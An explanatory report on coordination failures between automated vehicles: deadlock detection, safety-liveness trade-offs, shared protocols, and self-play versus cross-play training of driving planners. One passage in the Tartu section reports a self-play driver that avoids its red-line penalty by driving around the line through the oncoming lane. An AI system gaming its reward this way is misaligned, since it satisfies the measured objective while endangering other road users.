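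The autopilots also have very different stopping distances. From 15 m/s, Apollo needs 31.7 m to stop, Autoware 29.8 m, and CARLA's autopilot only 15.8 m. If an Apollo car followed a CARLA car at that speed and both started braking at once, Apollo would need a gap of about 16 m to avoid a collision. A planner that uses its own car's stopping distance for the car ahead would not allow for this difference, and a test with two Apollo cars would not reveal the error because both brake the same way.

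### Has anyone tested two different full stacks together?

No published test appears to put two different full driving stacks in one scene. Li and colleagues report results for each autopilot separately, and none for an encounter between, say, Apollo and Autoware. The multi-vehicle tests described earlier, by Cheng and colleagues and in *DMAVA*, used the same system in every car, as do all the large public studies of interacting stacks. Companies may have run mixed tests privately, and an obscure paper may exist.

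Much of the necessary software already exists. Li and colleagues connected both Apollo and Autoware to CARLA, made matching maps in each one's format, and can run several cars in a scene, each with an autopilot. The scenario format Cheng and colleagues use has a separate entry for each automated car's software settings.

A mixed test would also have to rule out chance as the cause of a collision. Apollo and Autoware can behave differently in two runs of the same scenario, because the timing of their internal components varies. Li and colleagues made their results repeatable by changing how Autoware schedules its components and turning off parallel processing in Apollo. Without such changes, a researcher would have to run each pairing many times before attributing a collision to the difference between the two planners.

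## Why do cautious vehicles block each other, and can shared rules prevent it?

A simulator can easily detect a collision because the two vehicles overlap. Deadlocks are harder to detect because cars that block each other just stand still, as they might in an ordinary queue, so the simulator needs a way to distinguish a deadlock from a queue.

Computer scientists use a drawing called a wait-for graph. Each car is a dot, and an arrow runs from one car to another if the first can't move until the second does. A deadlock is a closed loop of arrows. Take a tiny roundabout with three cars on it, each standing on the stretch of road that the car behind needs next. A waits for B, B waits for C, and C waits for A:

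$$A\rightarrow B\rightarrow C\rightarrow A$$

If C can leave by an exit, its arrow disappears. C drives off, then B moves up, then A, so the cars were only in a queue. If C cannot leave, a fourth car, D, waiting behind A is also stuck, but removing it would free nobody because it is outside the loop.

In 1971 Edward Coffman and two colleagues listed four conditions that must all hold for a computer to deadlock, and each has an equivalent on the road. A space holds only one car, a car keeps its space while it waits for the next one, nobody can force it to give up that space, and the cars wait for each other in a loop. Removing any one of these conditions prevents or ends the deadlock. A car that reverses removes the third, and a rule about who goes first prevents the fourth if everyone follows it.

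Cars can also keep moving without making progress, like the two identical cars described earlier that start and stop at the same time. Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026) call this livelock in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*. A wait-for graph that includes only stationary cars will not show it.

### How caution turns collisions into deadlocks

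Take the earlier example of two cars that each set off at random at a narrow gap, but let the probability at each step be $p$ instead of 1/2. If neither goes, they try again. The chance that the encounter ends with both setting off at once is

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+2p(1-p)}=\frac{p}{2-p}$$

and the average number of steps until at least one car goes is $1/(1-(1-p)^2)$.

| Chance of setting off at each step | Encounters in which both set off | Average steps until a car goes |
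|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 5.3% | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 0 | None | They never go |

Making both planners more cautious therefore improves safety and worsens liveness. If only one becomes more cautious, the other's vehicle still goes and the delay is small.

Sinhmar and colleagues point out that a planner preparing for the worst from every neighbour may find no forward movement safe. It can then end up in the bottom row unintentionally.

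Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CoSafe*, measured this trade-off in the CARLA simulator on 46 routes where two to eight automated cars had overlapping paths among other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. They tested three driving systems, each with and without ARGUS, a safety monitor that takes control of its own car when it predicts a hazard. Every automated car on a route ran the same system, and the monitors did not coordinate.

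| Driving system | Collisions without and with the monitor | Deadlocks without and with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| TCP | 21, 10 | 4, 6 |
| UniAD | 142, 25 | 9, 18 |
| VAD | 133, 26 | 1, 16 |

In total, collisions fell by 79% and deadlocks nearly tripled, from 14 to 40. Some of the new deadlocks probably replaced crashes, a trade most people would accept. Autoware, which ran without a monitor, had the fewest collisions (2) and the most deadlocks (21) of the seven systems in the study. Its cars completed only 45% of their routes on average.

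### How STCLocker finds deadlocks

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *STCLocker*, built a tool that searches for deadlocks, much as DoppelTest searches for collisions and traffic violations. Its first task is to work out who is waiting for whom. A neural network gives no reason for stopping, so the tool has to infer one from movement alone. It draws an arrow from car A to car B if two conditions hold:

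1. A has stood practically still for five seconds.
2. Just before A stopped, its likely path and B's overlapped in both space and time. The tool projects these paths from the cars' earlier movements with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion.

If the arrows form a loop, the tool flags a deadlock.

Its second task is to steer cars into trouble. It scores each scenario partly by how many of the cars' paths cross, and partly by how close the cars come to competing for the same crossing point:

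$$\phi_R=\min_{i\neq j}\big(|t_i-t_j|+v_i+v_j\big)$$

Here $t_i$ is the time at which car $i$ reaches the point $R$, and $v_i$ is its speed there. The score is 14 if two cars arrive 4 s apart, both at 5 m/s, and 5 if they arrive 1 s apart, both at 2 m/s. Scenarios with lower scores are more promising, but the sum mixes seconds with metres per second, so it is useful only for ranking scenarios.

The tool adjusts the cars' start times so that they reach the point where their paths cross closer together in time. If one car reaches that point 4 s after the other, the later car starts 2 s sooner and the earlier one 2 s later. When no paths cross, the tool adds a car whose route crosses the others, and it removes some cars once there are about six.

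Cheng and colleagues tested two systems in CARLA. Roach is a neural network that learned to drive by trial and error, and OpenCDA is a modular system whose cars communicate. The researchers ran each search five times for two hours at a junction, a T-junction, a roundabout and a motorway merge, then watched the recordings to confirm the deadlocks. These are average counts per run, summed over the four places:

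| System in every car | Search method | Deadlocks flagged | Deadlocks confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | Random | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Roach | DoppelTest | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Roach | STCLocker | 65.4 | 46.4 |
| OpenCDA | Random | 38.0 | 21.8 |
| OpenCDA | DoppelTest | 52.6 | 29.2 |
| OpenCDA | STCLocker | 122.8 | 48.2 |

Surprisingly, the communicating system had more flagged deadlocks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that OpenCDA's cooperation follows fixed rules, which generalise poorly and are very sensitive to the order in which the cars decide. In one case on a motorway, a car slowed down to join a platoon, a group of cars driving in close formation. The platoon's leader slowed down to avoid the joining car, and the two cars deadlocked.

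However, about 60% of the flagged OpenCDA cases were false alarms, and STCLocker's confirmed counts for the two systems are nearly equal. The random search supports the explanation better, because it doesn't steer the cars towards conflict and still produced four times as many confirmed deadlocks with OpenCDA as with Roach.

No simulation mixed Roach and OpenCDA cars, so these results concern cars that share an algorithm. The cars also had perfect perception. As with EVITA and DoppelTest, the counts don't show how often the failures would occur in normal traffic.

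Industry practitioners who assessed the method for *From Research to Practice* (2026) considered such deadlocks less critical than collisions and not a current priority. They thought the method might become more relevant in large environments with many vehicles. Austin, which has three robotaxi fleets, may already be such an environment.

### A protocol for every car

RSS tells cars how to avoid collisions but doesn't guarantee that they get anywhere. Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020), in *Rules of the Road*, designed a protocol meant to guarantee both. Their cars drive on a grid of squares, and in each time step they go through the following procedure:

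1. **Turn order.** Each car takes one turn per time step, in an order that depends on where the cars are. A car ahead decides before the cars behind it, and cars that are level decide together. Cars on different roads need no order. Cai and colleagues call this a quasi-simultaneous game, because it lies between deciding all at once and taking arbitrary turns.
2. **Intended action.** Each car has a behavioural profile, a list of ten rules in order of importance. Safety and traffic law rank above progress, so a car would rather wait than run a red light. It picks the action that best satisfies the highest-ranking rules.
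3. **Conflicts.** A car that wants to change lanes sends a request to any car level with it or behind it whose intended action clashes with its own. It may not do so if the other car couldn't brake in time.
4. **Precedence.** Each car counts the steps since it last made progress. The car with the highest count wins the conflict, and ID numbers break ties. Once a car makes progress, its count returns to zero.
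5. **Fallback action.** A car that loses must brake or carry on straight ahead. Every car also has a backup plan, which is to brake as hard as it can until it stops. No car may do anything that would make its own or another car's backup plan unsafe.

The ID numbers let otherwise identical cars take different roles. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* that two cars with the same strategy can't do this in a symmetric situation.

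### What Cai and colleagues proved

The safety proof works by induction, like the one for RSS. Suppose every car has a safe backup plan at the start of a time step. The protocol allows only actions that cause no collision and leave every backup plan safe, and braking is always one of them. Every car therefore still has a safe plan at the start of the next step, and so on indefinitely. The proof holds at any traffic density.

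Progress is harder to guarantee. The counting rule ensures that no car loses conflicts for ever, because a car that keeps losing gains a point at every step while the winners drop back to zero. But if cars fill a whole loop of roads, as in the three-car roundabout, the order of precedence makes no difference, since there is no free space to move into. Cai and colleagues therefore prove progress only for sparse traffic, which they define as

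$$N<M-1$$

where $N$ is the number of cars in the whole network and $M$ is the number of squares in its smallest loop, leaving out junctions. If the smallest loop has 20 squares, the guarantee covers at most 18 cars, even if the network is an entire city. Cai and colleagues call the condition conservative, because it allows for the worst possible arrangement of cars and destinations.

Their simulations exceeded this limit without a deadlock or a collision in 100 runs on each of three maps. When the runs ended after 250 steps, 77% of cars on the straight road had reached their destinations, compared with 36% and 43% on the two city grids. New cars kept entering, so many of the rest may just have needed more time.

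### Testing the premises

| Premise | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| Every car follows the protocol | People don't, and neither does a fleet that hasn't adopted it |
| Messages always arrive | A car may not learn that it has lost a conflict |
| Each car knows the positions and intentions of those nearby | Sensors make errors, and vans block the view |
| All cars accelerate and brake alike | A truck needs more room to stop |
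| Traffic lights control every junction | Many junctions have only signs, and lights can fail |
| No obstacles stand on the road | Delivery vans stop in the lane |
| Every car starts with a safe backup plan | A car may pull out of a driveway too close to another |

Some of these premises are simplifications that later work could relax. For example, Cai and colleagues expect to extend the protocol to other kinds of vehicle. But both proofs depend directly on the first premise. If one car cuts in too closely, the car behind no longer has a safe backup plan, and the induction fails. The progress proof also depends on cars reporting honestly how long they have waited. A company could make its cars win every conflict by having them report very long waits.

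The journal version, *Rules of the Road* (2023), still requires every car to comply and still guarantees progress only in sparse traffic. It adds a way to assign blame, which might deter companies from breaking the rules but wouldn't restore the guarantee if a car broke them.

The protocol also leaves little beyond route planning to a company's own software, because the shared profile and precedence rules determine each movement. The proofs therefore cover cars with different routes and destinations, but not different driving algorithms. They would not apply to the narrow street in Austin either, because every lane in the model has a legal direction and two cars never need the same lane in opposite directions.

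*OpenRing* (2026), a framework for factory vehicles, leaves more to the planner. It runs any planner inside a guard that prevents deadlock on one-way lanes. One simple planner gave vehicles each crossing in order of their entry times. Vehicles that had to follow this order deadlocked in 23 of 24 runs without the guard, and never with it. A fixed order can cause a deadlock if the vehicle due to go first is stuck behind one that has to wait for it. So even a rule that every vehicle follows can fail if it ignores where the vehicles are. Roads with human drivers would be much harder to guard than a factory floor.

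### How A-DRIVE gets cars out of a deadlock

*A-DRIVE* (Aoki and Rajkumar, 2022) assumes that deadlocks will happen whatever the rules are. Under a first-come, first-served rule, small errors in position or clock time can make two cars each calculate that the other came first. On a long single-track road, two cars may not detect each other until both are on it. In both cases, the cars can block each other even when they follow the same rule correctly.

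A car using A-DRIVE monitors its waiting time, the map, its sensors and any radio messages to detect that it is in a deadlock. Three rules then decide who has priority:

1. A car inside the shared stretch of road has priority over one outside it.
2. If the cars are all inside, the one that would find it hardest to back out has priority.
3. If they are all outside, they draw random numbers.

For the second rule, each car calculates a yielding cost:

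$$\chi=s\,D+t\,N_f$$

$D$ is the distance from a vehicle to the nearest place where it could pull in, $N_f$ is the number of vehicles behind it, and $s$ and $t$ are weights. Suppose $s$ is 1 per metre and $t$ is 20 per following vehicle. Car A is 40 m from a passing place and has two cars behind it, so its cost is 40 + 40 = 80. Car B is 10 m from a passing place and has no cars behind it, so its cost is 10. B reverses because its cost is lower.

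In traffic with human drivers, the cars can't all exchange these numbers, so each automated car shows its cost by how long it waits before it reverses:

$$\Delta=a\,\chi+R$$

Here $a$ is another weight and $R$ is a random time that breaks ties. The car's sensors may be unable to count the vehicles behind it, so this version of $\chi$ uses only whether there are any, not how many. In the example, $\chi$ becomes 60 for A and 10 for B. If each point adds half a second, A would wait 30 s and B 5 s, plus the random times, so B would reverse first. If a person were driving A, B would still wait and then reverse to let them through.

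Backing up is sensible, but it works only if the other driver uses the space. In Austin, the Cybercab reportedly backed up several times without clearing the jam. It also requires a planner that can reverse, and Wang and colleagues note that most driving systems can't. They attribute most of the deadlocks that remained under their own safety system to cars getting too close together for any forward path to work.

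Aoki and Rajkumar simulated a road with one lane closed for construction and 200 to 800 vehicles an hour from each direction. They compared A-DRIVE with a rule that always gives one direction priority, under which cars from the other side sometimes had to reverse several times. The two methods performed similarly in light traffic, but delays were shorter with A-DRIVE in heavy traffic and on long single-lane stretches. All the simulated cars were connected and automated, and the cars used the waiting-time version only when messages got lost. Aoki and Rajkumar report no test with human drivers or with cars that follow a different rule.

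### Comparing the remedies

Wang and colleagues compared several remedies on the same 46 routes. In their CoSafe system, a roadside computer collects the cars' planned paths and looks for collisions and loops of waiting cars. It takes over only the cars it considers unsafe, and chooses paths for them that fit together. It also remembers who should yield to whom, so that the cars don't keep changing places. The researchers then replaced this joint choice with simpler methods. TCP drove all the automated cars, and a stall means that a car stood still without waiting for another:

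| How the unsafe cars get their paths | Collisions | Deadlocks | Stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 21 | 4 | 4 |
| Each takes its own best path | 82 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed priority by expected arrival | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Random pauses | 26 | 8 | 6 |
| Joint choice | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The second row is the reverse of the ARGUS result, with almost no deadlocks but four times as many collisions. The joint choice reduced both, so the trade-off applies to cars that decide separately and doesn't always hold.

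Cars can follow **common rules** without radio if every car can see who has priority. But they must agree on the facts as well as the rule. Qi and colleagues note that fixed priorities fail when the other car follows different ones. In the table, priority by order of arrival reduced deadlocks but hardly reduced collisions, even when a roadside computer worked out the order.

**Communication** lets cars settle the order before they reach the conflict. In simulations from *Decentralized Opinion-Integrated Decision making at Unsignalized Intersections via Signed Networks* (Varma, Quan and colleagues, 2026), connected cars signalled to each other whether they would go or yield. They crossed without collisions, and the last car got out sooner than under a first-come, first-served rule. *Virtual Traffic Lights for Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) describes a central coordinator that settles conflicts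 between robots whatever planners they use. The coordinator reduced deadlocks compared with a fully decentralised system. CoSafe also worked fairly well when 30% of the roadside computer's messages were lost, with 3 collisions and 2 deadlocks.

The main obstacle is that rival companies would have to share their cars' plans and, with CoSafe, let an outside computer steer their cars. Even if they agreed, their cars could still run different software. Studies usually use one system in every car, but Wang and colleagues also tested CoSafe in scenes that mixed TCP, UniAD and LMDrive. In those scenes, CoSafe cut collisions from 51 to 9 and deadlocks from 6 to 2.

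Without CoSafe, the three systems averaged about 59 collisions and 8 deadlocks when each ran the routes without the others. Mixing them did not make either more common, but stalls rose from an average of 12 to 18. However, all three systems are trained neural networks, and the totals could hide particular pairs that interacted badly.

**Random waiting** requires no messages or agreement. Suppose two stationary cars each wait for a random time of up to 8 s, and each needs half a second to notice that the other has started. They set off too close together in about 12% of attempts, and can then stop and each wait for a new random time. The method also works when the other car always waits, because the random wait ends. Wang and colleagues' poor result for random pauses doesn't contradict this, since they made conflicting cars brake at random for at most 2 s, often while traffic was moving. But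 a false start is more serious on a road than in a computer network, where random waiting is common, and Qi and colleagues warn that random disturbances can make cars unsafe.

Cars could also use small differences that already exist. Sinhmar and colleagues give each robot a decision value $z$, which makes it speed up when positive and slow down when negative:

$$\tau\dot z=-\rho z+\tanh(u\,h)$$

The evidence $h$ is positive if the robot is due to arrive first and negative if later. The gain $u$ sets how strongly the robot responds, $\tau$ sets how quickly, and $\rho$ makes $z$ fade once the conflict is over. A robot that is slightly ahead speeds up and the other slows down, which widens the gap between them until the order is clear. Sinhmar and colleagues prove that this avoids collisions and deadlocks under certain conditions on sensing and braking. But every robot has to run the same controller,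 and two robots that meet head-on still need a new path.

Qi and colleagues use a similar mechanism but require only that the other vehicle accept one of the workable outcomes, so it could be a car that always waits or one that always goes first. Their method comes closest to what a robotaxi needs when it meets an unfamiliar one, though the guarantee covers only two vehicles at a time.

**Remote assistance** can resolve a deadlock because a person assigns the car a role. The other company doesn't have to change anything, but its staff may be handling the same standoff, and both teams could tell their cars to wait. Remote assistance also requires enough available staff, and Waymo had too few during the power cut mentioned earlier. None of these studies measured how quickly remote staff resolve a deadlock.

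## Do planners trained with copies of themselves cope with strangers?

Most remedies for deadlock need several companies to adopt the same rule or exchange messages. A planner could instead learn to handle encounters by training on them. In self-play, it trains with copies of itself, which are always available and improve whenever it does.

One neural network controls every car in the simulated scene, each from its own observations. In a simple version, a car earns +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for hitting something or leaving the road. The cars drive almost at random at first. After each batch of driving, the training program makes the network more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected, and all the cars continue with the updated network. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*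 that current simulators run 300,000 to 20 million steps per second on one consumer graphics card. They trained each planner for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving.

### Conventions that only copies share

Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go. In those games one side's gain is the other's loss, so a strategy that no opponent can exploit is safe against a stranger. On a road, both drivers lose if they collide, and there may be several equally good ways to avoid a collision. One self-play training run finds one of these ways, and another run may find a different one.

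Suppose two cars meet at a narrow stretch on a hill. Planner U has learned that the car driving uphill goes first, while planner D has learned that the car driving downhill goes first.

| Car going uphill | Car going downhill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| U | U | Both get through, the uphill car first |
| D | D | Both get through, the downhill car first |
| U | D | Both go, and they stop nose to nose or collide |
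| D | U | Both wait, and neither moves |

Each planner has a perfect record among copies of itself, and further testing among copies would never reveal a problem. When U and D interact, one arrangement fails on safety and the other on liveness.

Cross-play tests a planner with partners that somebody trained or built separately. If $J(A,B)$ is the average score when planner $A$ takes the first role and $B$ the second, the cross-play score of the pair is

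$$XP(A,B)=\tfrac12\big(J(A,B)+J(B,A)\big)$$

If each encounter earns one point when both cars get through, U and D each score 1 in self-play and 0 in cross-play. Researchers usually arrange such scores in a matrix with one row and one column per planner. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and the other cells show how the planners do with strangers.

### Other-play and the cross-play matrix

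*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) made the matrix a standard tool. "Zero-shot" means that the partners have never met or practiced together. One of the paper's motivating examples is cars from several firms that meet in new traffic situations every day.

Their simplest test has ten levers. Two players each pick one without talking, and they score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, because that scores highest with a copy. But nothing distinguishes the nine, so two separately trained agents match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Both would score higher by picking the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one a stranger can also single out.

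Self-play looks for the policy that maximises $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$, the score of the two players together. Other-play changes the goal to

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\;J\big(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the equal levers. The agent still trains with a copy, but a random relabelling disguises the copy each time, so arbitrary conventions stop paying off.

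Hu and colleagues then used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must give each other hints. The maximum score is 25. They trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs and three random seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. Each pair of agents played 10,000 games.

| Training method | Score with itself | Score with separately trained agents |
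|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and an extra task of predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they don't predict the differences in the last column. In one failing pair, an agent used a colour hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took it to mean that it should play the second.

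The paper also reports a small test in which twenty members of a board-game club each played once with an other-play bot and once with a self-play bot. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play bot. This self-play bot had scored much higher, 20.99, with agents that differed from it only in their seed.

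### Are different seeds a fair stand-in for different developers?

Planners from two companies would differ in their code as well as their seeds. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether differences in code matter. Their experiment involved no driving and used Yokai, a cooperative game that researchers have proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They made 22 implementations of other-play by varying details that developers might choose differently, such as network type, starting weights and learning-rate schedule. They trained each implementation with eight seeds, producing 176 policies.

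The researchers discarded eleven implementations that played too badly with their own copies. Among the other eleven, agents from the same implementation but different seeds averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85, which is not a meaningful difference.

This supports the usual practice of varying only the seed, but only under narrow conditions. One team wrote all 22 versions, and every version used the same training method. That method is designed to remove arbitrary conventions, so the result might not hold for plain self-play. Wolski and colleagues assume that the developers agreed on a training method beforehand, which robotaxi companies have not done.

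### Gigaflow

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) presents Gigaflow, a driving planner trained entirely by self-play. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026), it learned from 1.6 billion km of simulated driving in ten days. In a long test where the other cars were copies of itself, Gigaflow drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, counting both collisions and departures from the road.

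Gigaflow also did well with strangers. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) lists its results on three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator, where scripted vehicles make up the traffic. Gigaflow completed 97% to 99% of each route on average and never became permanently blocked, although it occasionally ran out of time.

The planner's training partners were more varied than plain copies, which probably helped. All the cars shared one network, but each received its own randomly chosen reward weights as an input. One car's weights might put avoiding collisions above everything else, while another's gave more importance to speed. The planner trained with many driving styles, though all came from a single algorithm.

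### What emerged in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues tried to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu. They trained two networks of different designs on a detailed map with 436 km of lanes. Each episode placed 32 vehicles in an area 200 m across. The vehicles ranged in size from a bicycle to a bus and had random reward weights. The network that completed more of its routes was trained on about 57 years of driving experience.

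The researchers then put two copies of the planner on course for a collision at junctions and roundabouts. One copy came along the main road, and the other from a side street that ended at a stop line. The cars never collided in the 63 scenarios, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them, although it had priority. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one scenario, so the copies had some way of settling who went first that depended little on the lines.

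The reward didn't include anything about respecting stop lines, so this isn't surprising. It is also harmless while every car runs a copy of the same planner. But a human on the main road would expect to go first, and would often meet a car driving as if the human would yield. That car might still brake in time, but a test with only copies can't show whether it would.

The CARLA routes gave some evidence of how the Tartu drivers cope with strangers. The drivers became blocked in 17% of scenarios. In one recurring case, the driver pulled out to pass a vehicle while a scripted car was approaching. Both braked before they touched, and then neither moved to clear the way. A copy of the driver might have backed up or steered around, but the scripted car wasn't programmed to, and the Tartu driver didn't do so either. In other cases the driver stopped in a tight turn that had enough room, so encounters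 with strangers account for only part of the 17%.

The driver collided with vehicles in CARLA about as rarely as Gigaflow did, but Sisask and colleagues list excessive reliance on other vehicles' cooperation among the likely reasons for its weaker results. They also reviewed 56 failures from another simulator, where the traffic consisted of IDM cars, which follow their lanes and don't swerve to make room. In 11% of those failures, the driver moved into another vehicle's lane and was hit from the side or behind.

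The driver also learned to avoid the training penalty for crossing a red line at traffic lights. The line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the driver sometimes went round the end of it through the oncoming lane.

The random reward weights produced drivers that behaved differently. Cars whose reward gave collisions a weight below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, were in about 19% of pairs but 49% of collisions. The other car's collision weight made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a crash takes cooperation, and that one driver has limited ability to prevent one alone.

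### One planner, eight kinds of traffic

Distelzweig and colleagues built the most direct test of how planners trained by self-play cope with strangers, a benchmark of 1,000 difficult scenes from real recordings, with dense traffic, merges and blocked lanes. They put one planner in each scene and varied what controlled the other cars. The planner scores zero on a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100, depending on how smoothly and accurately it drives.

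They tested a self-play planner with the simple reward described above, the rule-based PDM-Closed planner, and a hybrid of the two:

| Surrounding traffic | Self-play planner | PDM-Closed | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play cars of the same type | 59.5 | 29.2 | 74.0 |
| SMART, which imitates human driving | 47.2 | 30.4 | 62.9 |
| Aggressive self-play cars | 46.5 | 20.8 | 53.2 |
| IDM cars | 45.1 | 24.1 | 57.1 |
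| Normal self-play cars | 42.6 | 14.0 | 47.0 |
| A mix of aggressive, normal and cautious cars | 42.6 | 12.7 | 44.9 |
| Cautious self-play cars | 40.1 | 8.4 | 39.1 |
| Recordings | 37.1 | 20.7 | 52.4 |

In this experiment, the other cars were controlled by IDM, SMART, recordings or a second self-play network. This second network had a richer reward and drove the aggressive, normal and cautious cars. The self-play planner scored at least 12 points lower with other types of cars than with its own type, even when the others had also learned by self-play.

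Part of that drop may occur because the simple self-play cars are easy to drive among. The hybrid also did best with them, and PDM-Closed did nearly as well with them as with any other traffic. This explains the collision figures less well. The self-play planner almost never caused a collision with its own type, but caused about ten times as many with IDM cars. The richer reward made this gap larger. Training for up to 100 billion steps brought no steady improvement, so more practice with copies of itself apparently doesn't prepare a planner for other kinds of traffic.

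PDM-Closed and the hybrid did worst in cautious traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues explain that yielding cars block a planner that can't negotiate, so PDM-Closed often failed to reach its goal. The same trade-off between safety and liveness appeared in the deadlock experiments.

The hybrid uses PDM-Closed as long as that planner finds an acceptable path. If all 15 of its candidate paths fail, the self-play network proposes actions, and the hybrid checks each one by simulating the next second before choosing. The hybrid scored best in seven of the eight kinds of traffic, but its score dropped from 74.0 among simple self-play cars to 39.1 among cautious ones.

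### Adding half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues tried to steer self-play towards conventions people already use. They call their method spiced self-play because it adds a small amount of human driving to a large amount of simulated practice.

First, they trained a network to imitate recorded drivers. This "anchor" is a poor driver. With 30 minutes of data, it completed only 37% of test scenes without a collision or leaving the road. They then froze it and trained a second network by self-play, with a penalty for acting differently from the anchor:

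$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\big)\Big],\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a \tau(a)\ln\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

Training minimizes $\mathcal{L}$. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}$ is the ordinary self-play loss, which falls when the car earns more reward. $\tau(a)$ is the probability that the anchor would take action $a$ after observation $o$, and $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the new planner would. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, averaged over the situations the planner encounters in training. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.075.

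Suppose that in some situation the anchor brakes with probability 0.9 and drives on with probability 0.1. The divergence is zero if the planner does the same, 0.37 if it brakes half the time, and 3.8 if it brakes only 1% of the time. The penalty is therefore largest when the planner almost rules out something that people usually do. The planner can still depart from the anchor elsewhere, and it needs to, because the anchor drives badly.

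The researchers tested the results on 10,000 new scenes, once among replayed human traffic and once among copies:

| Human driving used in training | Collisions the planner caused among replayed people | All collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Full dataset, imitation only (SMART) | 1.6% | 6.1% |

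The first column counts at-fault collisions, in which the other vehicle was ahead and the planner's car was moving towards it. Given margins of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, the results for 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of human data are practically the same. Crashes also became less severe with human data, as the share involving a change in speed of more than 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

The planner without human data drove fast and went through narrow gaps. It finished an average scene in 3.8 seconds, compared with 6.4 for the spiced planner, which left more room and gave way more often.

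But overall success hardly changed. The planner finished 96.7% of scenes without colliding or leaving the road when trained without human data, and 96.8% when trained with 30 minutes of it. The gain was small because the planner trained with human data left the road more often (1.4% of scenes, up from 0.6%).

Replayed people can't react to the planner, so they never hesitate or wait for it. The test therefore contains no standoffs and cannot show whether the spiced planner would resolve one.

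IDM cars do react, and the researchers used them on the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths:

| Human driving used in training | At fault, replayed people | At fault, IDM cars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |

Human data helped much less consistently with IDM cars. This makes sense if the planner learned human conventions rather than a general ability to deal with strangers.

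By contrast, planners that trained only against replayed traffic did better in it than among copies of themselves, causing collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes compared with 0.8–1.2%. Training on a wider variety of roads also helped. A spiced planner caused collisions in 14% of tests in replayed traffic after training on ten scenes, and in 0.7% after training on 50,000.

### A larger anchor

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a large imitation model as the anchor for self-play. During training, this model has access to the whole scene, while each self-play car has access only to its own surroundings. Each car receives a small reward for every action that the model rates as likely for a human driver, in addition to a KL penalty. The finished planner has about 65,000 parameters and runs about ten times faster than the large models, which makes it useful for filling a simulation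 with traffic. It also scored higher on realism than plain self-play.

SPACER's penalty compares the probabilities the other way round, as $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$. Suppose people at a gap wait half the time and go half the time, and a planner waits 99% of the time. The divergence would be 1.6 in spiced self-play and 0.64 in SPACER. SPACER therefore leaves a planner freer to settle on one of several human habits. This could be a disadvantage in cross-play, where two planners might settle on different habits, but Chang and colleagues designed the method for realistic traffic, not for cross-play.

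### Cross-play between five drivers

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, ran cross-play with driving planners. Their method, NOMAD, takes a planner that has imitated drivers in one city and adapts it to another by self-play on the new city's map. It too uses a KL penalty to keep the adapted planner close to the original.

They trained five versions that differed only in their seed and tested all 25 pairings. For the move from Boston to Singapore, one of the best stages of training had a success rate of 92.7% whether the paired versions had the same seed or different seeds. They repeated this for 48 stages of training across three pairs of cities, and the two rates never differed by more than half a percentage point. Success means reaching the goal in time, so the rate measures liveness more than safety.

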